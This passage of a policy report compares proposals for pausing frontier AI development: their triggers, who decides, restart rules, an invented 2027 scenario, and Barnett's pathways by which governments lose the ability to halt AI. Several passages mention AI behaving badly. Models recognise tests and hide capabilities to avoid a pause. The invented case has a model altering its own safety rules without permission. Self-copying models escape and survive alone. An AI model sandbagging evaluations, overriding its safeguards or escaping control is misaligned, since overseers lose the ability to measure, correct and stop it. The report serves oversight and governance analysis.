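The treaty's stopping rule also doesn't make clear what should happen when an institute is unsure whether a model poses an unacceptable risk, which will often be the case. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose such a risk, but countries have to act only if the institutes determine that it does. The treaty would be much stronger if doubt were enough to stop the work.

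Another weakness is that each institute might be able to examine closely only the models developed in its own country, so the institutes would have to accept one another's results. American and Chinese institutes, for example, would each be under pressure to pass their own country's companies. China had no official institute in early 2025, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body inspect data centres to reduce suspicion. Joint testing teams would also help reduce it.

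Under the 2025 treaty, a failed audit would stop one model, while Barten's 2024 version would have halted all potentially unsafe training in every member country. The treaty has no procedure for resuming. A developer would presumably fix the model and ask for another audit, but the treaty doesn't require the second audit to be harder than the first, whereas coordinated pausing might.

### Who decides in each plan?

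| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What stops | Who may restart it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and Schuett | Failed capability test | Developers, an auditor or a regulator, depending on the version | The failed model and similar ones | The same body, once the model is safe enough |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Training size, then a failed audit | AI safety institutes | The failed model | No rule given |
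| AI Kill Switch Act | Incident | Secretary of homeland security | One company's system, or part of it | No rule given; a court can overturn the order |
| IFP | Automated research above a threshold | CAISI, which writes the thresholds | Nothing by force; companies move resources | The companies |
| AI Futures Project, risk ceiling | Estimated risk above a monthly limit | US government, using several assessors | Whatever keeps the company above the limit | The company, once its estimate falls |
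| Amodei | Much greater capability, or unacceptable risk | US government | Use of the new model for 60 to 90 days; a release or training run if the risk is unacceptable | Nobody needs to after the wait; otherwise the government |
| Aguirre | Training size or speed of computing | An international agency | Runs and clusters above the limit | The agency, by raising the limit |
| Miotti and colleagues | Training size or a banned capability | National regulators, later international bodies | Unlicensed development, and superintelligence for 20 years | Regulators, for work they can license |
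| Hendrycks and colleagues | A rival's attempt at superintelligence | Each rival state | The rival's project, through sabotage | The rival, at the risk of another attack |
| Scher and colleagues | Political decision, then training size | The United States and China | Large training runs and some research | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Plan A | Political decision; later, AI that matches the best human experts | The United States and China | New training at first; later, further gains in capability | The two governments |

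Whether a halt happens also depends on the default if the responsible official does not act. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises an OpenAI framework under which CAISI would have to test every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. If CAISI were too understaffed to finish its tests on time, every model could still be released. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, an emergency order stays in force if the secretary ignores a company's appeal.

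If the United States and China cannot agree, MIRI's proposed treaty keeps existing limits in place, but an emergency tightening by the head of the Technical Body lapses after 30 days. Keeping the tighter limit until both countries voted to remove it would be safer, though neither may want to give an official that much power.

### An invented case

The following case is invented. In March 2027 an American company finishes training a model and finds that it can do most of the company's AI research. The model follows instructions, has harmed nobody and is not on sale. The company tells no one for 30 days, and in that time the model triples the speed of the company's research. The nearest Chinese company starts eight months behind. During the month the American company does three months' work and the Chinese company does one, so the lead grows from eight months to ten.

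Under coordinated pausing, the model would probably fail a test for dangerous capabilities, since common lists of them include AI development. If the scheme were voluntary, outsiders would probably learn of the result only from a whistleblower. A shared auditor would learn of it at the next test, and could stop the model and tell the other members to pause similar ones. The Chinese company could continue all its work unless it had joined the scheme.

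The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not apply. The model has done what its developer wanted, and capability alone is not an incident under the bill. The company has concealed the model's ability, but the bill covers only concealment by the AI system itself. If the model changed its own safety rules without permission on day 20, outside any test, that would count as a loss of control. But the company would have 15 days to report it, so the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) might not hear until day 35. Even then, the company could argue that the bill does not cover a model it has never offered to anyone. If DHS won that argument, it could shut down the model, while competitors in both countries carried on.

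The risk ceiling would work better, because the assessors would have an employee's access and might notice the model within days. They could still miss it if the company let only a few trusted people use it. If they found it and raised their estimate of the company's risk for the next month from 0.5 to 2 percent, the company would exceed the 1 percent limit and might have to stop using the model for research. The Chinese company could continue. If it looked likely to overtake the American companies, the AI Futures Project would let them speed up again.

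Under the conditional treaty, the American institute should already know about the model, because the training run would have crossed the compute threshold. It might not know about the new ability. If it tested the model every 90 days, and the discovery was equally likely to fall at any point between tests, the chance of a test during the silent month would be

30 ÷ 90 ≈ 33 percent.

If the institute judged the risk unacceptable, the US government would have to pause the model. The Chinese company could keep training until a Chinese institute objected to the company's model, and by then the company might have nearly caught up.

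The case shows why a rule about dangerous abilities needs a duty to report them. IFP wants companies to publish information about how far AI has automated their research, and wants Congress to protect whistleblowers. A short deadline for reporting a large jump would be more useful here than either measure, because a company could make several months' worth of progress during a one-month delay.

### Should governments fix the line in advance?

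People can sometimes agree on a threshold for action before they agree about the danger. *If-then commitments* use this approach. A company or government names a capability in advance and promises a particular response if a model reaches it. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, discusses how AI companies already use them in their safety policies to decide when they need better security. A treaty would extend these commitments to governments and could make the promised response a pause.

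IFP argues that concrete thresholds could help people who disagree about AI policy compromise, because some of their disagreement is about what AI will be able to do. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028, while a simple forecast by the evaluation group METR has AI doing over 99 percent of the tasks by 2032. Someone who thinks full automation will never happen could accept the same threshold as people who hold either of these views, expecting that it would never be reached. This is a strong argument for fixed triggers, although a sceptic might still worry that a badly chosen test would trigger a halt by mistake.

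A numerical limit leaves less room for argument. Scher and colleagues cite a 1974 US-Soviet treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The comparison works better for limits on training compute than for capability tests, but it is still imperfect, because kilotons measure the explosion itself while FLOP measures only the computation used to train a model.

Capability tests are still unreliable. A small change in a question's wording can change a model's score considerably, and Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify that a system is safe. By 2026 the newest models also often recognised that they were being tested. A model may behave well in what it identifies as a test but differently in use, and it could hide its capabilities to avoid a pause.

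The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect deliberate underperformance in AI research. Auditors could train the model further on research tasks to see whether its scores jump, and have AI search the company's records for signs that the company had taught the model to do badly. This is plausible for a skill auditors can test safely and often, but detection would be much harder for biological weapons, where nobody should attempt the real task.

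Weak tests have drawn two opposing responses. Righetti, who assumes that governments will need proof of danger before they act, wants tests whose results would convince almost anyone, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make developers prove that a model is safe, as companies must in other dangerous industries, though they accept that developers cannot yet explain how their models reach conclusions. When the evidence is uncertain, training continues if the government has to prove danger but stops if the developer has to prove safety. Because current tests are poor, who has to prove what probably matters more than the exact threshold for a halt.

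The people who decide on a halt may also change the threshold when a model gets close to it. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing would be good once companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. In August 2026, its researchers' median estimates for that milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. But they warn that a government planning to wait for this milestone might change its mind, or that AI might pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agreed it had passed this one. A company making billions from a model would have a reason to prolong the argument. Some researchers therefore wanted aggressive pacing to start immediately, while others thought that would be neutral or only slightly good. All wanted the government to start with moderate pacing as practice.

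A training limit is harder to change unnoticed than a capability test, because anyone can see when the number changes. It may be best to let a training limit stop work automatically and use capability tests only to decide what may go ahead. The conditional treaty comes close to this, but it lets training above the limit continue while the auditors work.

### What would have to be true before work resumed?

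The proposals contain much less about ending a halt than about starting one. MIRI's treaty has the clearest rules for restarting a single project. A country that finds an illegal training run must stop it and report it, and the run can resume only with the Technical Body's approval. For ending the halt as a whole, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as a long record of success in controlling AI. They add that leaders may first want to deal with unemployment, concentrated power and the risk of war.

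Each of these conditions is reasonable, but together they could make the halt permanent. The council decides by consensus, so either the United States or China could refuse to lift the limits, and the two seem unlikely to agree that they had solved the problem of concentrated power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might have to choose between keeping the agreement, at the risk that a secret project succeeds, and taking the risk of abandoning it and building superintelligence themselves.

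*A Narrow Path* sets a period of 20 years, which is easy to check but doesn't depend on whether anyone has learned to control superintelligence. Plan A instead makes supervision the condition for resuming training. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, the whole world would first stop new training, then resume after long negotiations, under rules that require frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. Governments could meet this condition much sooner than MIRI's, because they would not have to solve the safety problem first.

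A halt could also end because the agreement collapses. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, rates collapse a bigger danger than secret projects. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that chips stockpiled under the deal would make the race after a collapse faster, and that how much this matters depends on how dangerous AI was to begin with. A faster race could hardly make things worse if extinction was already 99 percent likely. But if the chance was only 10 percent, because a shortage of computing power would have kept progress gradual, the stockpile could make a disaster much more likely.

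People who are less worried about AI therefore have more reason to insist on a restart rule before they sign. The rule could allow training to grow in small steps, each after a successful audit, giving a country that lost patience with the halt a legal way to continue.

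## How long will governments still be able to halt AI development?

A trigger is useless if governments can no longer enforce a halt when it fires. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) describes 15 developments that could leave governments unable to enforce the halt in MIRI's treaty, which would cap training size, monitor data centres and restrict some research. Peter Barnett of MIRI co-wrote several of the plans described earlier. MIRI posted the paper on its website in June 2026, and Barnett presented it at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML.

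That halt is meant to stop anyone from training a "catastrophically dangerous" model. Barnett uses the term for models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, models that could substantially help to build such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. A model that is very good at AI research could therefore qualify even if it has never harmed anyone.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

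Barnett sorts the 15 pathways into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new ones | Owners learn to fool the monitoring |
| Training limits | Training methods keep improving; new kinds of AI need far less training | Developers train across many small clusters; research restrictions fail | |
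| Dangerous models | Someone trains one; its weights get out; a model that can copy itself and survive alone gets out | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads to more countries, or the United States and China go to war | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody will punish violations |

The pathways can also lead to or worsen one another. According to Barnett, eight of the other 14 could directly lead to someone training a dangerous model. For example, a developer can train one on chips that governments have lost track of. Once such a model exists, it makes other problems worse. Restrictions on human researchers achieve little if AI can do the research, and states have more reason to refuse inspections that cover every use of AI as well as training.

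The ratings are one researcher's judgement. "Reversible" can also be misleading, because a government that has refused inspections for five years can reverse that policy in a day, but chips will have spread and training methods will have improved in the meantime.

### From better methods to monitoring that fails

The most important chain begins with *algorithmic progress*, the improvements in method that let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If it falls by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to fall by a factor of F is

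log F ÷ log g.

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. MIRI's treaty bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of that. The capability would come within the limit after

log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

at the slow rate, or

log 100 ÷ log 60 ≈ 1.1 years

at the fast one. Governments could respond by lowering the cap, but a cap works only on chips that inspectors can see. The treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and one of those can perform 10²³ operations in about 73 days. The table continues the example, with a middle column for a tenfold yearly gain, the best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

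| Computing needed | What has changed | 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | The treaty's cap no longer rules it out | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| 10²³ FLOP | An unmonitored cluster can do it in 73 days | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |
| 3 × 10²² FLOP | A single H100 can do it in a year | 7.4 years | 3.5 years | 2 years |

Governments could also monitor smaller clusters. To keep pace with a threefold annual gain, they would have to cut the limit from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to fewer than two after the second. With a tenfold annual gain, they would have to cut it to fewer than two in the first year. Inspectors who began with a few hundred data centres would soon have to look for single servers in universities and offices. Barnett thinks controlling AI through computing hardware would probably become infeasible if one consumer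 graphics chip could train a dangerous model.

Chips are getting cheaper as well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing per dollar grows about 1.3 times a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in the efficiency of methods, this would cut the cost of a given capability by a factor of 3.9 a year, so a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in about 3.4 years. Many more groups could then afford to break the rules.

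A developer could get around monitoring through *distributed training*, which links many unmonitored clusters over the internet. Frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing better ways to do this. Barnett cites Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights that was trained over the internet by participants who did not have to trust one another. Governments could make such training harder by limiting the memory in unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or leaving the search to intelligence agencies. But a competent adversary might disguise the traffic.

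A halt could eventually fail without anyone noticing, even if the monitoring equipment works perfectly. Inspectors would see only permitted work in the data centres while someone trained the forbidden model elsewhere.

However, the table assumes that methods improve as fast during a halt as before it. MIRI's treaty would restrict research on these methods, and researchers would have less computing power for experiments, so progress should slow. Barnett thinks any halt longer than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research. If those restrictions worked even moderately well, the slow column might be too pessimistic.

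### Why the estimates differ so much

The threefold estimate comes from a study of models released between 2012 and 2023, and it leaves out post-training. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used models from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training. For each level of ability, Scher fitted a trend line through the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach it. The average slope, weighted toward the levels Scher trusted most, implied that the compute needed falls 60-fold a year, and the median slope implied 16-fold. Scher expects about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80 percent chance of a figure between 2 and 200. At rates in that range, the fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP would take between ten months and six and a half years.

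Other estimates are mostly lower:

- the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 6;
- *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates between about 3 and 4, including one that Amodei gave in 2025;
- Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a central value of 6, but their methods gave anything from 1 to 50.

Poor data cause much of the disagreement. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and models soon reach top scores on the tests, so researchers may have only a few data points from which to estimate a trend. Epoch AI notes that this has occasionally produced estimates of 30,000-fold gains per year, which are not credible.

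The studies also measure different things. Much of the gain may come from better training data, including text written by stronger models. In *distillation*, a small model learns from a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities and needed only 3 percent of its training compute. The fastest estimates describe this kind of catch-up, where a model with the ability already exists. If a halt began before anyone had built a dangerous model, developers would have none to copy, and the compute needed to build one would probably fall by less than a factor of 60 a year. A reader of the LessWrong version of Scher's post thought that even gains of 16 to 26 times overstated real catch-up progress, though they were reasonable for benchmark scores.

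Efficiency gains also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that modern models train only about eight times as efficiently as an older design in very small runs. An earlier study had estimated the decade's gain at 22,000 times. The new experiments can explain most of the difference if the benefits of two major changes keep growing with the size of the run.

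This helps inspectors, because it means better methods benefit small clusters least. Epoch AI calculates that the results imply a yearly gain of 2.23 times at 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, the capability in the example would come within reach of an unmonitored cluster after 8.6 years instead of 6.3. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the 2.23 estimate depends on extending the trend to 100,000 times more compute.

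A government cannot plan on any one of these numbers. A threefold gain is a reasonable assumption for a halt that starts soon and restricts research. Tenfold is safer if frontier companies keep training and publishing while governments prepare, and AI that automates research could push the rate higher.

### A model nobody can prove they deleted

If a company trained a dangerous model and later decided to delete it in front of foreign inspectors, the inspectors could not tell whether another copy existed. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

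Barnett calls verifiable deletion of a model's weights an unsolved problem. Ordinary training makes it harder, because developers run many copies of a model on different chips at once and save versions along the way in case something fails. Even a tamper-proof log of every file would not prove that the weights were gone, because someone might reconstruct them from physical signals that the chips give off. The developer could do this far more easily than an outside thief, because it has the hardware in its own building.

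Governments would therefore have to monitor the developer's chip use from the moment a dangerous model existed, and guard against anyone taking the weights. Even this might come too late if someone had already taken them. If only a few people had the weights, the authorities might keep the weights from spreading further, though they could never be sure. After a public release it would be too late. Even an electromagnetic pulse, one of MIRI's last resorts against a model that copies itself, might fail because some data centres have shielding.

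Theft could have the same effect. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview, the head of the Alignment Research Center argues that AI companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. If China stole a model while AI was rapidly improving itself, the companies could no longer slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong.

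Being unable to verify that every copy of a model has been deleted is most serious for misuse by small groups, because a terrorist may need only one copy. A state that wanted to run thousands of AI researchers would also need many chips, so in a race between states the problem matters mainly if chip tracking has also failed.

### No warning at the edge

Barnett does not give a date by which governments must act, because none of the pathways has a clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. Before training a model, developers cannot reliably predict what it will be able to do, and nobody can measure whether a given system could set off dangerous AI development by itself. Governments might learn only afterwards that they had passed the point of no return. Barnett concludes that they should act early rather than wait for clearer signals.

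The argument is sound for steps that take little effort now and would be hard to take later. It is weaker as a reason for more demanding steps, because someone could have made it in 2016 and could make it again in 2036. It also treats the gradual loss of the ability to halt AI development as though it might happen at a definite point. Barnett accepts that states could, as a last resort, switch off or disconnect their chips and let rivals verify that they had done so. As long as states can find the chips, most of the hardware and political pathways would make a halt harder but not impossible. The dangerous-model pathways are different because a government cannot recall a model file that thousands of people have downloaded.

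### Would acting now cost little?

The paper makes five recommendations. Barnett describes their present costs as relatively small but gives no figures.

| Recommendation | What governments would do | Who would bear the cost now |
|---|---|---|
| Track existing chips | Find stocks at home and abroad; fight smuggling; require new chips to prove their location before they work; steer small buyers towards cloud services | Chip sellers, and buyers who want their own hardware |
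| Keep chipmaking concentrated | Restrict exports of chipmaking machines to countries unlikely to accept inspections | Machine makers and the countries refused |
| Develop chip monitoring | Fund research or require chipmakers to do it | Taxpayers or chipmakers |
| Track AI capabilities | Require reports on capabilities, incidents and chip stocks; protect whistleblowers; perhaps place permanent inspectors in companies | AI companies and the agencies that supervise them |
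| Start diplomacy | Exchange data-centre locations and news of capabilities with rivals, above all between the United States and China | Governments, which give up some secrecy |

The claim holds up well for public spending. A rough estimate based on earlier proposals includes $84 million a year for a larger CAISI, up to $13.5 million for the first year of location checks, and up to $50 million for a first secure data centre. The total is less than $150 million, about what Anthropic spent on computing every three days in the first half of 2026. It excludes large-scale chip monitoring, which could cost billions but which governments would not need to install yet.

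The burdens on computing users are harder to dismiss, and they would exist even if no halt ever came. If chips stop working whenever their location can't be verified, a fault in the system could shut down a legitimate business. A university or a small country that has to rent computing from an American cloud company also loses some independence.

Two of the recommendations are also in tension, because controls on chipmaking machines are meant to hold China back, while diplomacy needs China's trust. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if it thinks it will need a global treaty. American policy is already mixed. Barnett cites a Reuters report that Washington cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies in May 2026, so chips also spread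 legally.

Even a government that doubts the danger can justify reporting rules, whistleblower protection, research on monitoring and early talks, because they impose little burden, but limits on who may buy chips need a stronger case.

### How soon might governments need a halt?

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues sharply shortened the AI Futures Project's forecasts. They now think that a *superhuman AI researcher* will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies slow down deliberately. A company with such an AI would rather work without any human researchers than work without AI, even if it could hire the world's best researchers. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Before this update, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast for a superhuman AI researcher, and he gave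 only a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029.

Their main evidence is a study of Anthropic by METR, which spent 11 weeks looking at internal data and interviewing staff. According to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had gained points on a combined index of tests 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the extra speed by October 2026. On those figures, AI alone would raise the pace to

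1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

times its historical rate, which matches the figure that Lifland and colleagues use.

This is strong evidence that something has sped up at Anthropic, but weaker evidence about the cause. Other assumptions about how hard the test questions were gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The public version of the report omits the evidence that growth in training compute cannot explain the change. METR presents the 80 percent figure as a guess.

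The forecasters' own record is another reason for caution, because their forecasts have moved a lot within a year and could move back. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up this large by November, and they have not settled why it was wrong. That month, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed. Earlier in the year, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace their *AI 2027* scenario predicted, a figure they later revised to 75 percent.

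Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. He sees a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years that AI systems could keep making themselves much better with a fixed supply of chips. He still puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20 percent, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent.

The evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that on November 29 its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Both statements could be true if AI's help has only recently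 begun to show, or if it mainly makes up for problems that are getting harder. The October report deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it rests on measurements, but both provide little evidence about Anthropic.

If governments began a serious programme in January 2027, then on the earlier estimates, monitoring equipment for existing data centres would be ready between early 2028 and early 2029, and most chips would have secure locks between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The forecasts below concern different milestones, so the comparison is rough. The middle row comes from Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. At the start of that year, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away.

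| Forecast | Monitoring equipment | Locks on most chips |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | Too late | Too late |
| Patel: AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030 | Probably in time | Too late |
| Erdil: full automation, median 2040 | In time | In time |

A second problem with chip locks is that better methods may keep reducing the computing needed for a given capability. If that amount falls to a third each year, then by the time the locks are widespread it will be between 1/420 and 1/6,600 of what it is today. A limit chosen in 2027 would then be useless, so the locks would have to enforce a far lower one.

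Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, but his estimates still support preparing for a pause. He gives a 20 percent chance of superhuman AI before 2029, in which case it would arrive before the monitoring equipment or only just after it. If the AI Futures Project is right, the programme is already too late for the first dangerous systems, and governments would have to start with measures that need no new technology.

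### Reasons to think the window is wider

Governments still have some important advantages. Most AI computing is in large, visible data centres, a handful of factories make nearly all the new chips, and few researchers can advance the frontier. Barnett accepts these points and adds that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature.

Concentration can be misleading, though, because a secret project needs a certain number of chips, not a certain share of the world's total. Suppose the world has 10 million H100-equivalents and 1 percent of them, 100,000, are untracked. If the total doubles every year for three years while the untracked share falls to 0.5 percent, governments will appear to be tracking chips better, but the number of untracked chips will have quadrupled to 400,000.

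Governments can already send inspectors into data centres or have the chips switched off with little preparation, and the AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose a first form of pacing almost immediately. These options weaken the claim that a halt will soon be impossible. They do less to answer Barnett's worry about the damage a halt would do, since governments will be more reluctant to switch off chips as hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on them. AI companies will also have more money to spend on lobbying.

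Another objection is that early rules may target the wrong danger. Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that runaway self-improvement is not imminent. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that whether to slow AI down to prevent one is the right debate. A training cap designed to prevent runaway self-improvement would do little about a model that becomes dangerous by running for longer, or about a terrorist using an existing model. Barnett concedes that research on how AI might cause harm is at an early stage and that tests often miss important abilities, so today's regulators could easily set limits in the wrong place.

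*Live disagreements with people around me* (KatjaGrace, 2026) argues in reply that the stakes of regulating too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating too little. Grace expects badly chosen rules mostly to slow AI by accident, and sees little risk that a society that stopped would take an extremely long time to start again. This is persuasive for anyone who already thinks the danger is large, but it leaves out rules that use up political support without restricting the dangerous work, such as a ban on new data centres that lets research continue in the old ones.

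Most of the measures on Barnett's list avoid this problem because they commit governments to very little. Knowing where the chips are and what the newest models can do would help governments deal with terrorism, theft or a runaway system, and would help them find out which of these to worry about. A training cap or a research ban depends on governments judging the danger correctly, so they have more reason to wait for evidence before imposing one, provided they use the time to collect it.
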